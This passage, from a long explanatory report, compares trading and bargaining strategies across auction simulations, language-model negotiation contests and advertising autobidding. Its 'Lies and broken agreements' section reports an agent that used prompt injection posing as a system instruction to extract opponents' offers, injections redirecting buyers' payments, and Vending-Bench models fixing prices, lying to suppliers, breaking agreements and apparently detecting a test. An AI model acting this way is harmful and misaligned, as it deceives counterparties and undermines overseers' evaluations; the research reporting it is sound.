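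If the best ask is 1.10 instead, the bid waits at 1.05, and GVWY makes no profit if a seller takes it. GVWY therefore earns money only by accepting offers that others have posted, but it never misses one by holding out for a better price. With the ask at 0.99 and the best bid at 0.97, SHVR would bid 0.98, earning slightly more than GVWY if a seller accepted and nothing if none did. ZIC would bid high enough to trade at once only about one time in fifteen.

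Two GVWY traders can also profit from each other, but all the gain goes to whichever arrives second. If a seller with a minimum of 0.80 posts that price first, a buyer with a limit of 1.05 pays 0.80 and earns the full 0.25.

GVWY takes any standing offer within its price limit, so its order aggressiveness is high but its aim is very modest. Its results are evidence that a trader doesn't have to push for the best price to do well against traders that do. But its aim is modest only within each trade, since it accepts every new unit it receives, however much it has already earned that day.

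### The Santa Fe tournament

In 1990, the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, held a double-auction tournament for computer programs, with prizes proportional to trading profits. Rust, Miller and Palmer compared 30 of the programs in *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (1994). They found that a simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed programs that predicted prices statistically, optimized explicitly or used sophisticated learning algorithms.

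Todd Kaplan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, had entered the winning program. It waited while the others negotiated, then took the standing offer when the best bid and the best ask came close together or time was running out. The runner-up was remarkably similar, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), so Kaplan's win is less likely to have been luck. Speed probably mattered little, since the programs traded in synchronized steps.

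The prizes gave every entrant a reason to earn as much as possible, so the patience of Kaplan's strategy was not a sign of a limited aim. But waiting works only if other programs post prices. Miller, Palmer and Rust report in the institute's summary that, with the tournament's mixture of programs, traders usually achieved nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade. Hanifan and colleagues explain that the market becomes less efficient when too many traders adopt Kaplan's strategy, because traders who wait don't help establish a price. If everyone waited, there would be no offers to take until the deadline approached. A strategy like this could spread because it is profitable, then earn less as more traders use it.

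### Asking for too much

A trader that demands more profit on each deal may earn less overall. Hanifan and colleagues observed this in markets where every trader ran the ZIP algorithm at the same speed. The buyers they followed began by bidding about 90% of their limits or more, and all traded quickly. They then tended to bid lower in each new period. In the last period none of them traded, although all could have raised their bids and still made a profit. One buyer demanded a margin of nearly 25% until the end.

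The researchers changed ZIP so that it lowered its profit margin as a deadline approached. The new version, ZIPP, earned significantly more than ZIP, both when each traded in a separate market and when they competed directly. ZIPP also beat GDX, but AA beat ZIPP when the two competed alone.

A newer contest shows the same trade-off in a different kind of market. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) had nine programs negotiate freight prices, both as shippers with goods to send and as carriers with trucks. Each program had six turns per negotiation, so being faster gave no advantage. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers. Shippers preferred the cheapest carrier they had agreed a price with, and carriers preferred the shipper that paid most.

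One program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and adjusts to increase a numerical reward. It faced no rivals on its own side during training. For each deal, it set an aspiration level between the worst price it could accept and an ambitious target, and it accepted any offer that met that level. When carriers were scarce, it was the most successful carrier, earning an average of $142 per negotiation above the route's reference price.

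When shippers were scarce, the same program found a match in only 16% of negotiations. The best carrier in that market was a program that calculated the expected value of each possible offer:

| Carrier, when shippers were scarce | Negotiations that led to a match | Average earned per match | Average earned per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | 16% | about $255 | $41 |
| Expected-value optimizer | 76% | about $99 | $75 |

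The optimizer earned less than half as much per match, but nearly twice as much overall.

Better optimization clearly helped carriers in the balanced market but made almost no difference among shippers. The top four carrier programs in that market all used learning or explicit optimization, while the two with fixed rules came last and on average accepted less than the reference price. Among the shipper programs, one that used learning did badly because its training conditions didn't match the contest's. The other eight, including both with fixed rules, did not differ significantly in the balanced market.

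### Learning programs in double auctions

Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, tested whether learning programs could beat simple ones that already had good settings. Each simple program picked a target profit at random from a set range, but accepted a standing offer if it yielded at least a certain fraction of that target. For example, a program with a target of 6 that was willing to take half would accept an offer that yielded a profit of 4.

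Earlier researchers had looked for stable mixes of settings, in which no trader could gain by switching to another setting the researchers had tried. Wright let several learning methods trade against these mixes and choose how much profit to demand. The learners' earnings levelled off at or near those of the simple traders. The same methods did find improvements against unstable mixes, so they could learn something useful.

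Researchers had optimized the simple programs too, but they did it before trading began, when they searched for the settings. A program that computes very little while it trades may therefore rely on a lot of earlier optimization. A firm can do its hard optimization overnight and run a fast, simple rule during the day.

Learning programs with the same aim and design can also get different results by chance. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which three market makers of the same design trained from scratch in the same market. Only one finished with positive average returns. Another began to find a profitable strategy near the end, and the third never did. If the three had differed in their aims, an observer might easily have attributed the winner's success to its aim.

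Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) added selection to a contest of this kind in *FinEvo*. Their double auction had 20 types of trader, including fixed rules, neural networks that forecast prices, reinforcement learners and language models. A type's share of the population grew when its estimated value was above average, while random switching kept some variety. In 128 simulations of a single trading day in July 2025, two forecasting networks earned the most. Most other types lost money, including PPO, a well-known reinforcement-learning method.

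The winners changed with the news. After an artificial piece of very bad news, a few language-model traders came to dominate the market, while very good news spread the market across more types of trader. Success depended on circumstances and rivals as well as method, which fits the Bristol results.

### An experiment with profit targets

The programs in these contests differ in how well they optimize and how they set prices, but none has a profit target at which it stops trading. Wright's simple traders and the freight program accept a good enough result on each deal, then start again with the next. The contests are therefore evidence about optimization strength, but they don't show how a program that stops at a target would do against one that maximizes profit.

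A clean comparison could be modeled on PRZI, a trader from the Bristol simulator with a single setting, from −1 to 1, that changes it smoothly from SHVR through ZIC to GVWY. *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races* (2021) describes markets in which such traders adjust their own settings as they compete, and *Nonstationary Continuum-Armed Bandit Strategies for Automated Trading in a Simulated Financial Market* (2022) introduces another method for learning the setting. Because one program covers the whole range, researchers can change how it prices without replacing it, and a similar setting could control how much profit is enough.

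For example, researchers could train copies of one learning program with different rewards:

maximizer: reward = profit for the day

bounded-aim design: reward = profit for the day or T, whichever is smaller

The target, T, could range from half an average day's profit to several times as much. A bounded program stops for the day once it has earned T. All copies would have the same learning method, information and number of turns.

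Training with a capped reward is a better test than adding a stop command, because a cap can change decisions long before the program reaches its target. Suppose T is $6 and a program can choose between a certain $6 and an even chance of $14 or nothing. A maximizer takes the gamble, with or without a stop command, because it is worth $7 on average. The bounded program takes the certain $6, because it gets no extra reward for anything above $6 and the gamble is therefore worth only $3 to it.

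The researchers would mainly compare how much each version earns per trade before the bounded one reaches its target. They would need to repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger learning methods and different mixes of rivals, because both affected the results of the earlier contests.

A study of survival would also have to let traders go out of business. Programs in the Bristol simulator can't trade at a loss, so their reserves don't matter. Suppose instead that each program pays costs of $4 a day and closes when its savings run out. A maximizer that earns $10 on a normal day saves $6, while a bounded program that stops trading once it has earned $6 saves $2. Ten days without trades would cost each program $40. The maximizer could save that much in 7 normal days, but the bounded program would need 20. A bounded program could therefore trade just as well as a maximizer and still be more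 likely to fail early on. Its owner could reduce this risk by starting it with more capital or by raising its daily earnings target until it had built up a reserve.

The experiment should also compare a market where every trader receives the same number of units with one where richer traders receive more. A bounded program would keep its opportunities in the first market however rich its rivals became, but might lose them in the second even if it traded well. The difference would show how much of the harm came from rivals outgrowing it. Computing costs would be small. Snashall and Cliff estimated that running their million or so sessions on commercial cloud services would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

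## Do aggressive instructions help language-model agents that trade and bargain?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also act as agents that buy, sell and negotiate for a user. A designer sets such an agent's goal by writing instructions, called a prompt, in ordinary English. Researchers can therefore tell two copies of one model to bargain differently while giving both the same budget and number of turns, which they can't do with the private code of real trading firms.

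### Warm and dominant negotiators

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). They invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the second, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a lease. Every agent in a round negotiated with every other, for 180,098 negotiations in total.

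A stronger model then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. The researchers estimated the effect of each trait with the other held fixed, as Lande and Arnold's method does. Multiplying their estimates by 50 shows what a large difference in each score was worth to an agent:

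| Negotiation | 50 points more warmth, all negotiations | 50 points more warmth, deals only | 50 points more dominance, all negotiations | 50 points more dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Chair | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | no clear effect | +28 points |
| Lease | +226 points | −90 points | no clear effect | no clear effect |

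Warm agents earned more in all four negotiations because they reached more deals, although they usually got slightly worse terms in each deal. Dominance clearly raised an agent's total earnings only in the chair sale, where the average agent gained about $28.

In the lease negotiation, an agent scored 500 points if the talks failed and about 2,700 on average if they succeeded, which happened 63% of the time. A colder agent that gained an extra 90 points per deal would score lower on average if its success rate fell by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

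One entrant named an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did well with instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. The two agents differed much more in manner than in ambition, so an agent's warmth doesn't show that its aims are limited.

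The effects were also small. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 0.2% of the variation in earnings from individual chair sales. Most of that variation came from the opponent or from chance, but even for agents' average earnings, the two traits explained only about a tenth of the variation. The designers chose their own prompts, so skilled designers may have written prompts that were both warmer and better in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal.

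### Designers who turned to dominance

After the first round, the designers saw how their agents had performed and could rewrite their prompts. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average, even though warmth had raised earnings in the first round and dominance had not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the shift.

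If agents had multiplied in proportion to their first-round earnings, the population would have become warmer. It became more aggressive because people rewrote the prompts, perhaps expecting tougher agents to earn more. In the Price equation, this rewriting counts as change within programs, and it worked against selection. Competition can therefore spread aggressive designs for a while even when they earn less, as long as designers misjudge which designs win.

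### Tough instructions in an office market

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic set up a market in which agents traded its employees' real belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and told an interviewing program what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then negotiated on the company's chat system without further human help. Software chose at random which agent went next, so speed gave no advantage. In the version whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

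Some participants told their agents to be friendly, while others told them to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Items from aggressive sellers went for roughly $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price a buyer paid.

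Whether to adjust for asking prices depends on why aggressive sellers asked for more. If they owned more valuable things, the adjustment is right, but if they asked for more because they were aggressive, it removes part of the effect of aggression.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more per item, but the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. A $3 saving would be substantial, since the median price was $12. Participants chose their own bargaining style and dealt with colleagues they would see again, so this market was much friendlier than most.

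### When aggressive offers pay

Aggressive bargaining succeeded in an experiment by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. They compared 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built Bayesian agents in the same multi-player bargaining games. The Bayesian agents, which update their estimates by the rules of probability, gained the most from trade by making aggressive proposals, even though other players often rejected those proposals. The language models bargained more conservatively and gained about as much in total as the humans.

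This is good evidence that cautious offers can leave money unclaimed. It doesn't isolate the effect of aggressiveness, because the researchers built the Bayesian agents specifically for these games, and the agents may also have calculated better. A suitable test would run the same Bayesian agent with bold and cautious settings, leaving its calculations unchanged.

How much a bargainer loses when an offer is rejected may explain much of the difference from the MIT competition. Suppose a bold offer would earn $10 and has a 30% chance of acceptance, while a modest one would earn $4 and has an 80% chance. If a rejection ends the talks, the bold offer is worth $3 on average and the modest one $3.20. If the bargainer can follow a rejected bold offer with the modest one, the plan is worth $3 + 0.7 × $3.20 = $5.24, provided the bold offer doesn't offend the other side.

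*Agentic markets*, an article on AI in commerce, notes that language-model agents' performance depends strongly on their prompts, their design and the environment they act in. Results from one bargaining game may therefore not carry over to another.

### What a stronger model is worth

Anthropic ran four copies of its office market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The participants didn't know about this comparison. Because the models were assigned at random, comparing them provides better evidence than comparing bargaining styles.

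People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold the same ruby for $35. These price estimates cover only completed trades, so they may overstate Opus's price advantage if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

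The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. If customers can't tell that an agent is costing them money, they have little reason to replace it, so a market may select for capability more slowly than we would expect from the prices.

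Other evidence also favours stronger models, though the size of the advantage varies. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than they would have if the agents had been equally capable, much less than the roughly 12% that Opus saved buyers in Project Deal. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had a semester of negotiation training and coaching just before the task. Software that guided the agents' reasoning improved weak and middling models a lot but the best models much less, so a firm with a weaker model might catch up partly through better design.

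Preparation helped even when the underlying model stayed the same. NegoMate, the overall winner of the MIT competition, had instructions to analyse its objectives, decide how much each issue mattered and set a walk-away point before bargaining. A human could also do this, but probably not before each of nearly 400 negotiations. One winner is weak evidence about the value of preparation, but the result is consistent with those for stronger models, which also made better decisions in pursuit of the same goal.

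### The first offer

Speed gave no advantage in the MIT competition or in Anthropic's market. It mattered a great deal in a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, used to study agents that shop for customers and agents that sell for businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. Its agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions and receives proposals. The researchers scored each purchase as:

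customer's gain = value of the order if it meets every requirement (otherwise zero) − price

Bansal and colleagues told the buying agents to maximize this gain, but every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. The models accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and, in most cases, almost never accepted the third. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model in one of the tests, chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

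It is less clear that faster proposals won over better ones. The researchers used three identical businesses to test whether the order of search results mattered, but they don't specify whether the businesses differed in the test of proposal order. If they were identical too, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first proposal. Indirect evidence suggests that taking the first proposal can leave customers worse off. When the researchers gave agents a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

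A seller with modest aims could exploit this bias. It could charge a fair price, stop after ten sales a day and still win customers by replying first. The buyers also usually settled for the first offer that seemed acceptable despite their instructions, which shows that telling an agent to maximize does not necessarily make it do so.

Unlike the speed advantage in an order book, this one depends on a habit of the buying agents. A designer could remove it by making them wait for several proposals before choosing, which would have much the same effect as a batch auction. The experiment also used a fixed market in which agents did not learn from earlier purchases. Customers who kept getting poor meals might eventually switch to a more patient agent.

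### Lies and broken agreements

Goal aggressiveness also includes a readiness to break rules, which can help an agent when its opponents are easy to fool. In the MIT competition, an agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction and asked them to list their offers, from opening to final. It promised that it would not see the answers. This trick, called prompt injection, made it one of the best agents at securing value for itself.

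But the agent ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on opponents, which lowered its overall score in the competition. It would have ranked higher in a market that rewarded only profit. The negotiations were also one-off, so no opponent could remember the trick and refuse to deal with the agent again.

Bansal and colleagues tested similar tricks, along with fake awards and false warnings about competitors. Prompt injection often redirected all payments to the dishonest business when the buyer used GPT-4o or one of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. The reward for cheating therefore depended heavily on the buyer's model and may shrink as better models spread.

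Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, tests conduct over a longer period by having an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Each model's main score is an average of only five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Researchers observe how different models behave instead of instructing them how aggressive to be.

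Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most in the solo test that Futurism reported in early 2026, turning $500 into just over $8,000 on average. The website Claude World reports that, in the Arena, the model persuaded three rivals to fix prices and sold stock at markups of 22% to 75% to a competitor that urgently needed it. The site also reports signs that the model detected it was in a game, which might have changed its behaviour.

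Later contests had conflicting results. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone, while the Opus models lied, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a brief summary of that company's work. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with a record profit of $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol lost even though it had cheated first, by agreeing to a minimum price and immediately undercutting it.

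Breaking a price agreement could raise an agent's profit, but only until rivals react. Suppose three machines sell 300 cans a day between them, each can costs $1, and the owners agree to charge $2.50. Each owner sells 100 cans and earns $150. If one secretly charges $2.25 and sells 200, that owner earns $250, while the other two sell 50 cans and earn $75 each. Once they match the lower price, all three earn $125 each, less than they did under the agreement. An agent that can break 11 agreements must therefore keep finding rivals willing to trust it.

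Opus 5's victory doesn't show how much of its profit came from cheating, because the model also differed from its rivals in capability. Newer models haven't become steadily more honest or more ruthless. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it returned to deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. Researchers could measure how much dishonesty adds to profit by entering several copies of one model in the Arena, forbidding half of them to lie or break agreements, and repeating the contest many times.

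### Live trading contests

Researchers have also begun to let language models trade in live markets. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a benchmark cited by Gong, tests them on shares and cryptocurrencies. Live prices make such contests realistic, but a short contest is a poor measure of skill. Suppose two agents make unrelated bets with borrowed money, and each one's yearly return has a standard deviation of 60 percentage points. If one agent's expected return is 10 percentage points a year higher, it has only a 51% chance of being ahead after two weeks, and 55% after a year.

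As in the Kelly example, traders that take more risk often lead early on, and borrowing can put even an agent without skill in first place. If ten agents trade at random and one borrows enough to make its returns vary three times as much as the others', that agent has about a 31% chance of finishing first and the same chance of finishing last. Each of the others has less than an 8% chance of finishing first. A fair contest would therefore need many runs with equal limits on borrowing.

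## What do advertising auctions reward?

Most traits that help a trading firm could also help an advertiser. Speed is the exception, because bidding faster helps little once a bidder meets the deadline. Advertisers usually leave the bidding to autobidding software.

### The bidding problem

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, describe the main products. The oldest gets as many clicks as it can from a daily budget. A newer one maximizes sales or sign-ups while keeping their average cost below a target. A more general version uses a target return, which is the value an advertiser wants for each dollar it spends. With both kinds of limit, the software's problem is:

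maximize the total value of the views won

subject to: spend ≤ B and value ≥ τ × spend

Here B is the budget and τ (tau) is the target return. To solve the problem, the software assigns a multiplier to each limit. The multiplier μ (mu) is the extra value the software could get from one more cent of budget, and λ (lambda) is the extra value it could get if the return target allowed one more cent of spending. A limit that makes no difference has a multiplier of zero.

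A view worth v that costs p adds v to the total. It also uses up p of the budget, and it allows v/τ of spending under the return target while using p of it. It is worth buying if:

v + λ(v/τ − p) − μp ≥ 0

Solving for p gives the highest price worth paying. In a second-price auction, the software should bid exactly that amount:

bid = v(1 + λ/τ) / (λ + μ)

This works because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. The software wins every view worth its price and no others. *ROI-Constrained Bidding via Curriculum-Guided Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives an equivalent formula.

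In this formula, every bid is the view's value times the same number. If neither limit constrains the program, λ and μ are both zero and the formula divides by zero. This happens because the program maximizes value regardless of cost, so it would pay any price if the limits didn't keep its bids finite.

A program that maximizes profit bids v, or v/(1 + μ) if it has a budget. Aggarwal and colleagues note that many advertisers find this goal hard to use because they would have to put a monetary value on a click or a sign-up. These advertisers may therefore maximize clicks because it is easier, not because competition has made them more ambitious.

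### Four views at 4 cents each

Suppose four views are worth 10, 6, 5 and 3 cents to an advertiser, and each costs 4 cents. The table shows what different programs would do:

| Program | Bid per cent of value | Views won | Value | Spend | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit | 1 | 10, 6, 5 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Maximizes value, target return of 2 | 0.75 | 10, 6 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Maximizes value, target return of 1.5 | 1.5 | 10, 6, 5, 3 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
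| Maximizes value, budget of 8 cents | 0.75 | 10, 6 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With a target return of 2, the program can't buy the third view, which would have earned a cent, because the three views together would return only 1.75 (21 cents of value for 12 cents). With a target of 1.5, it buys all four views, including one that costs a cent more than it is worth, because the good purchases raise the average return enough to cover the bad one. The advertiser earns 8 cents instead of a possible 9 in both cases, because the program bids too low with the first target and too high with the second.

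(In the formula, λ = 4 gives the bids for a target of 2, and λ = 1.2 gives those for a target of 1.5. The program with a budget of 8 cents has μ = 4/3. Slightly different multipliers would win the same views.)

A high bid is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm's owner is ambitious. The owner may have set the target return too low, which is easy to do when the return is measured in revenue rather than profit. A shop that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit before advertising needs at least $3.33 in sales per dollar of advertising to break even. If it sets a target of $2, thinking this will double its money, the software may bid high enough to lose money on every sale.

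### A target is not a stopping point

Autobidding software that is beating its target return keeps buying rather than stopping. In the model in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024), such a program raises its bids because it can buy more and still meet the target. It continues until its average return has fallen to the target or nothing is left to buy.

A program with a bounded aim might instead have to get 16 cents' worth of views as cheaply as possible. At 4 cents a view, it would buy the two best views, as would the program with a target return of 2. But if the price fell to 2 cents, the program with a target return would buy all four views, for a profit of 16 cents on spending of 8. The bounded program would still buy two, for a profit of 12 cents on spending of 4.

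The bounded program would earn less total profit but a higher return on each cent spent. Which one looks more successful depends on whether the owner has another good use for the 4 cents it saved. A researcher who saw only the bids at the original price couldn't tell the two programs apart.

This kind of software can follow bounded instructions. Aggarwal and colleagues mention that advertisers' limits can include a guaranteed number of wins or a maximum bid. A maximum bid is only a constraint, but a program that had to win 1,000 views and gained nothing from winning more would have a bounded aim.

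### Budget pacing

Nobody knows the formula's multipliers in advance, because they depend on which views will come up during the day and what they will cost. Software that starts with too low an estimate of μ may spend the whole budget by lunchtime and miss cheaper views in the evening. Pacing means adjusting the multiplier as the money is spent.

Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple rule by Balseiro and Gur for a profit maximizer with a budget. After each auction, the program compares what it paid with the average amount it can afford:

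new μ = μ + step × (price paid − budget per auction)

If the result is negative, the program uses zero. Suppose an advertiser has $100 for 1,000 auctions, or an average of 10 cents per auction. With μ at 0.5, the program bids 40 cents for a view worth 60. If it wins and pays 30 cents, then with a step of 0.03 and prices in dollars, μ rises by 0.03 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.006, which slightly lowers the next bids. If it loses, it pays nothing and μ falls by 0.003. Two losses therefore cancel the increase from one win, and the program settles near the point where it wins a third of the auctions at 30 cents each, which uses exactly its budget. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) uses the same principle to promote online content, raising the multiplier when spending is too fast and lowering it when spending is too slow.

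This rule needs very little computing, and in a steady market it performs almost as well as perfect foresight. Balseiro and Gur proved that its total shortfall grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of auctions, so with 100 times as many auctions, the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per auction is a tenth as large.

The proof assumes that values and prices keep coming from the same random distribution. In real markets, holidays, news and rivals' changing bids alter that distribution, so a program that anticipates such changes can still do better than the simple rule. But it can gain no more than the simple rule's shortfall from the best possible result, which may be small on an ordinary day.

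### Bid shading

Offering less than a view is worth in a first-price auction is called shading. Google's ad exchange switched to this kind of auction in 2019, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. *Bidding Agent Design in the LinkedIn Ad Marketplace* (2022) gives the amount to maximize:

(adjusted value − bid) × chance of winning with that bid

The adjusted value is the view's value divided by the budget multiplier. A higher bid wins more often but earns less per win, so the software needs an estimate of rivals' likely bids.

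For example, suppose a view has an adjusted value of 6 cents, and the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4 cents:

| Bidder | Bid | Chance of winning | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly thinks the best rival bid could be anywhere from 0 to 8 cents | 3 cents | 50% | 1.5 cents |
| Knows the true range | 4 cents | 100% | 2 cents |
| Knows the true range but bids harder | 5 cents | 100% | 1 cent |

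The best-informed bidder earns a third more than the one with the wrong estimate, though both have the same goal of maximizing profit. The bidder that offers 5 cents wins every auction but earns the least. Ranking the programs by share of auctions won would put this bidder level with the best.

### Who survives: advertiser, intermediary or platform?

The advertiser and the platform that runs the auction have a stake in each bid, and sometimes so does an intermediary that bids for many advertisers.

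An advertiser prospers if its ads bring in more than they cost, which depends heavily on its product, prices and website. Advertisers therefore compete mostly as whole businesses, such as shops or airlines, and bidding is a small part of that competition.

An intermediary needs to keep its clients. Clients usually can't observe what would have happened without the ads, so they may judge the intermediary by clicks and reported sales. An agency that reports impressive numbers could outlast one that spends its clients' money better.

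A platform that bids for several clients in the same auction has less to gain from making its software more aggressive. If it runs four bidders for one slot, one wins and three lose, however aggressively they all bid. But the platform gains if its clients spend more. At the fixed prices in the four-view example, the seller receives 8 cents from the program with a target of 2, 12 from the profit maximizer and 16 from the program with a target of 1.5.

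A client with a target return τ can never spend more than its budget or its total value divided by τ, whichever is smaller. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that value-maximizing programs often spend up to this limit. A platform might therefore promote these programs for the revenue they bring in, even if some clients would earn more by maximizing profit. This pressure favours higher spending, but it comes from the platform's interests, not from the success of the advertisers that bid hardest.

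Data also accumulates at the platform. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the models that predict a view's value can learn from many advertisers over long periods. A new advertiser that uses the platform's software benefits from these predictions on its first day, while a new intermediary must collect its own data or buy it.

### What data is worth

The best evidence on data comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, studied more than 70,000 advertisers that wanted to sell through their own websites. These sites usually contain code that tells Meta, which owns both platforms, when somebody buys something. Meta uses these records to predict which users will buy, and shows those users the ads.

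The researchers set the software to optimize for clicks instead of purchases on a small share of each campaign's traffic, and left the rest unchanged. Meta can observe clicks on its own platforms, so the click version needed no data from other sites. In both versions, the researchers withheld the ads from some randomly chosen users. The difference in purchases between people who could see the ads and people who couldn't shows how many customers the ads brought in.

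With purchase data, the median cost of an extra customer was $38.16. With clicks as the goal, the median advertiser gained 6.2 fewer customers per $1,000, which raised the cost by 31%, to $49.93. About 90% of the estimated differences were in favor of purchase data. Purchase data also led to more long-term customers per dollar over the following six months.

Losing the tracking data hurt small advertisers much more than large ones. Wernerfelt and colleagues couldn't determine why, but a rule that deprived everyone of such data might widen the gap between large and small firms.

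The experiment changed both the data and the goal. The software presumably optimized for clicks as strongly as it had for purchases, but people who click a lot do not always buy. The loss therefore came from optimizing for the wrong goal, and a more powerful click maximizer might not have recovered it. This is evidence that it is valuable to have a goal the software can measure accurately, which in this case required outside data.

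The result also applies only when one advertiser loses its purchase data and the others keep theirs. If all advertisers lost theirs, demand for the most promising users might fall, along with the price of reaching them. Wernerfelt and colleagues deliberately left such effects out. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time. Meta has an interest in showing that tracking pays, although it had no right to restrict the study's publication based on its findings.

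### Which advertisers keep advertising?

In *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023) measured something closer to survival, the revenue that ads bring in. Their experiment, also at Meta, covered more than 200,000 American advertisers. On average, each dollar spent on ads brought in $3.31 of revenue. A shop that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising would keep about 99 cents of that, slightly less than the dollar it spent.

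The researchers divided advertisers by how often they updated their campaigns, which they treated as a sign of learning, and by how much good data they collected about customers' actions. Eight months later, they checked who was still advertising. To protect company information, they published only rates relative to the most active group:

| | More data | Less data |
|---|---|---|
| More updates | 1.00 | 0.60 |
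| Fewer updates | 0.82 | 0.31 |

Among advertisers that updated often, those with more data were 67% more likely to still be advertising. Among advertisers with more data, those that updated often were only 22% more likely to still be advertising. Data was therefore more strongly associated with staying, but the researchers did not randomly assign either practice. A rich, well-run company might collect better data, adjust its campaigns more often and stay in business for other reasons.

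Advertisers with higher returns were more likely to stay, except in the group with less data and fewer updates, where they were no more likely to stay than advertisers with lower returns. Selection by results may therefore be weakest among the advertisers that measure their results least.

Tadelis and colleagues make clear that an advertiser that stops advertising hasn't necessarily failed. A shop may have moved its advertising elsewhere. A concert promoter that has sold every ticket has no reason to keep advertising, but these data don't distinguish it from a bankrupt one. Because an advertiser with a bounded aim stops once it has what it wants, this measure could count its complete success as a failure.

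### How much does a better bidding method add?

Engineers have put great effort into bidding software and made it better at optimizing, but its goal has stayed much the same. Methods from 2018 used reinforcement learning, and newer ones use generative models, the kind of AI behind image generators. *PRO-Bid* (2026), a generative method, still maximizes total value while staying within a budget and meeting a return target. When the advertiser's target measures the same thing it wants to maximize, such as sales, the software needs to choose only one number at each step, the multiplier that applies to all its bids.

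How much can a better choice of this number add? Take a profit maximizer in a second-price auction, and suppose the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twice what the view is worth. If the bidder offers the view's value times 1 + e, where e is its error, its average profit is:

best possible profit × (1 − e²)

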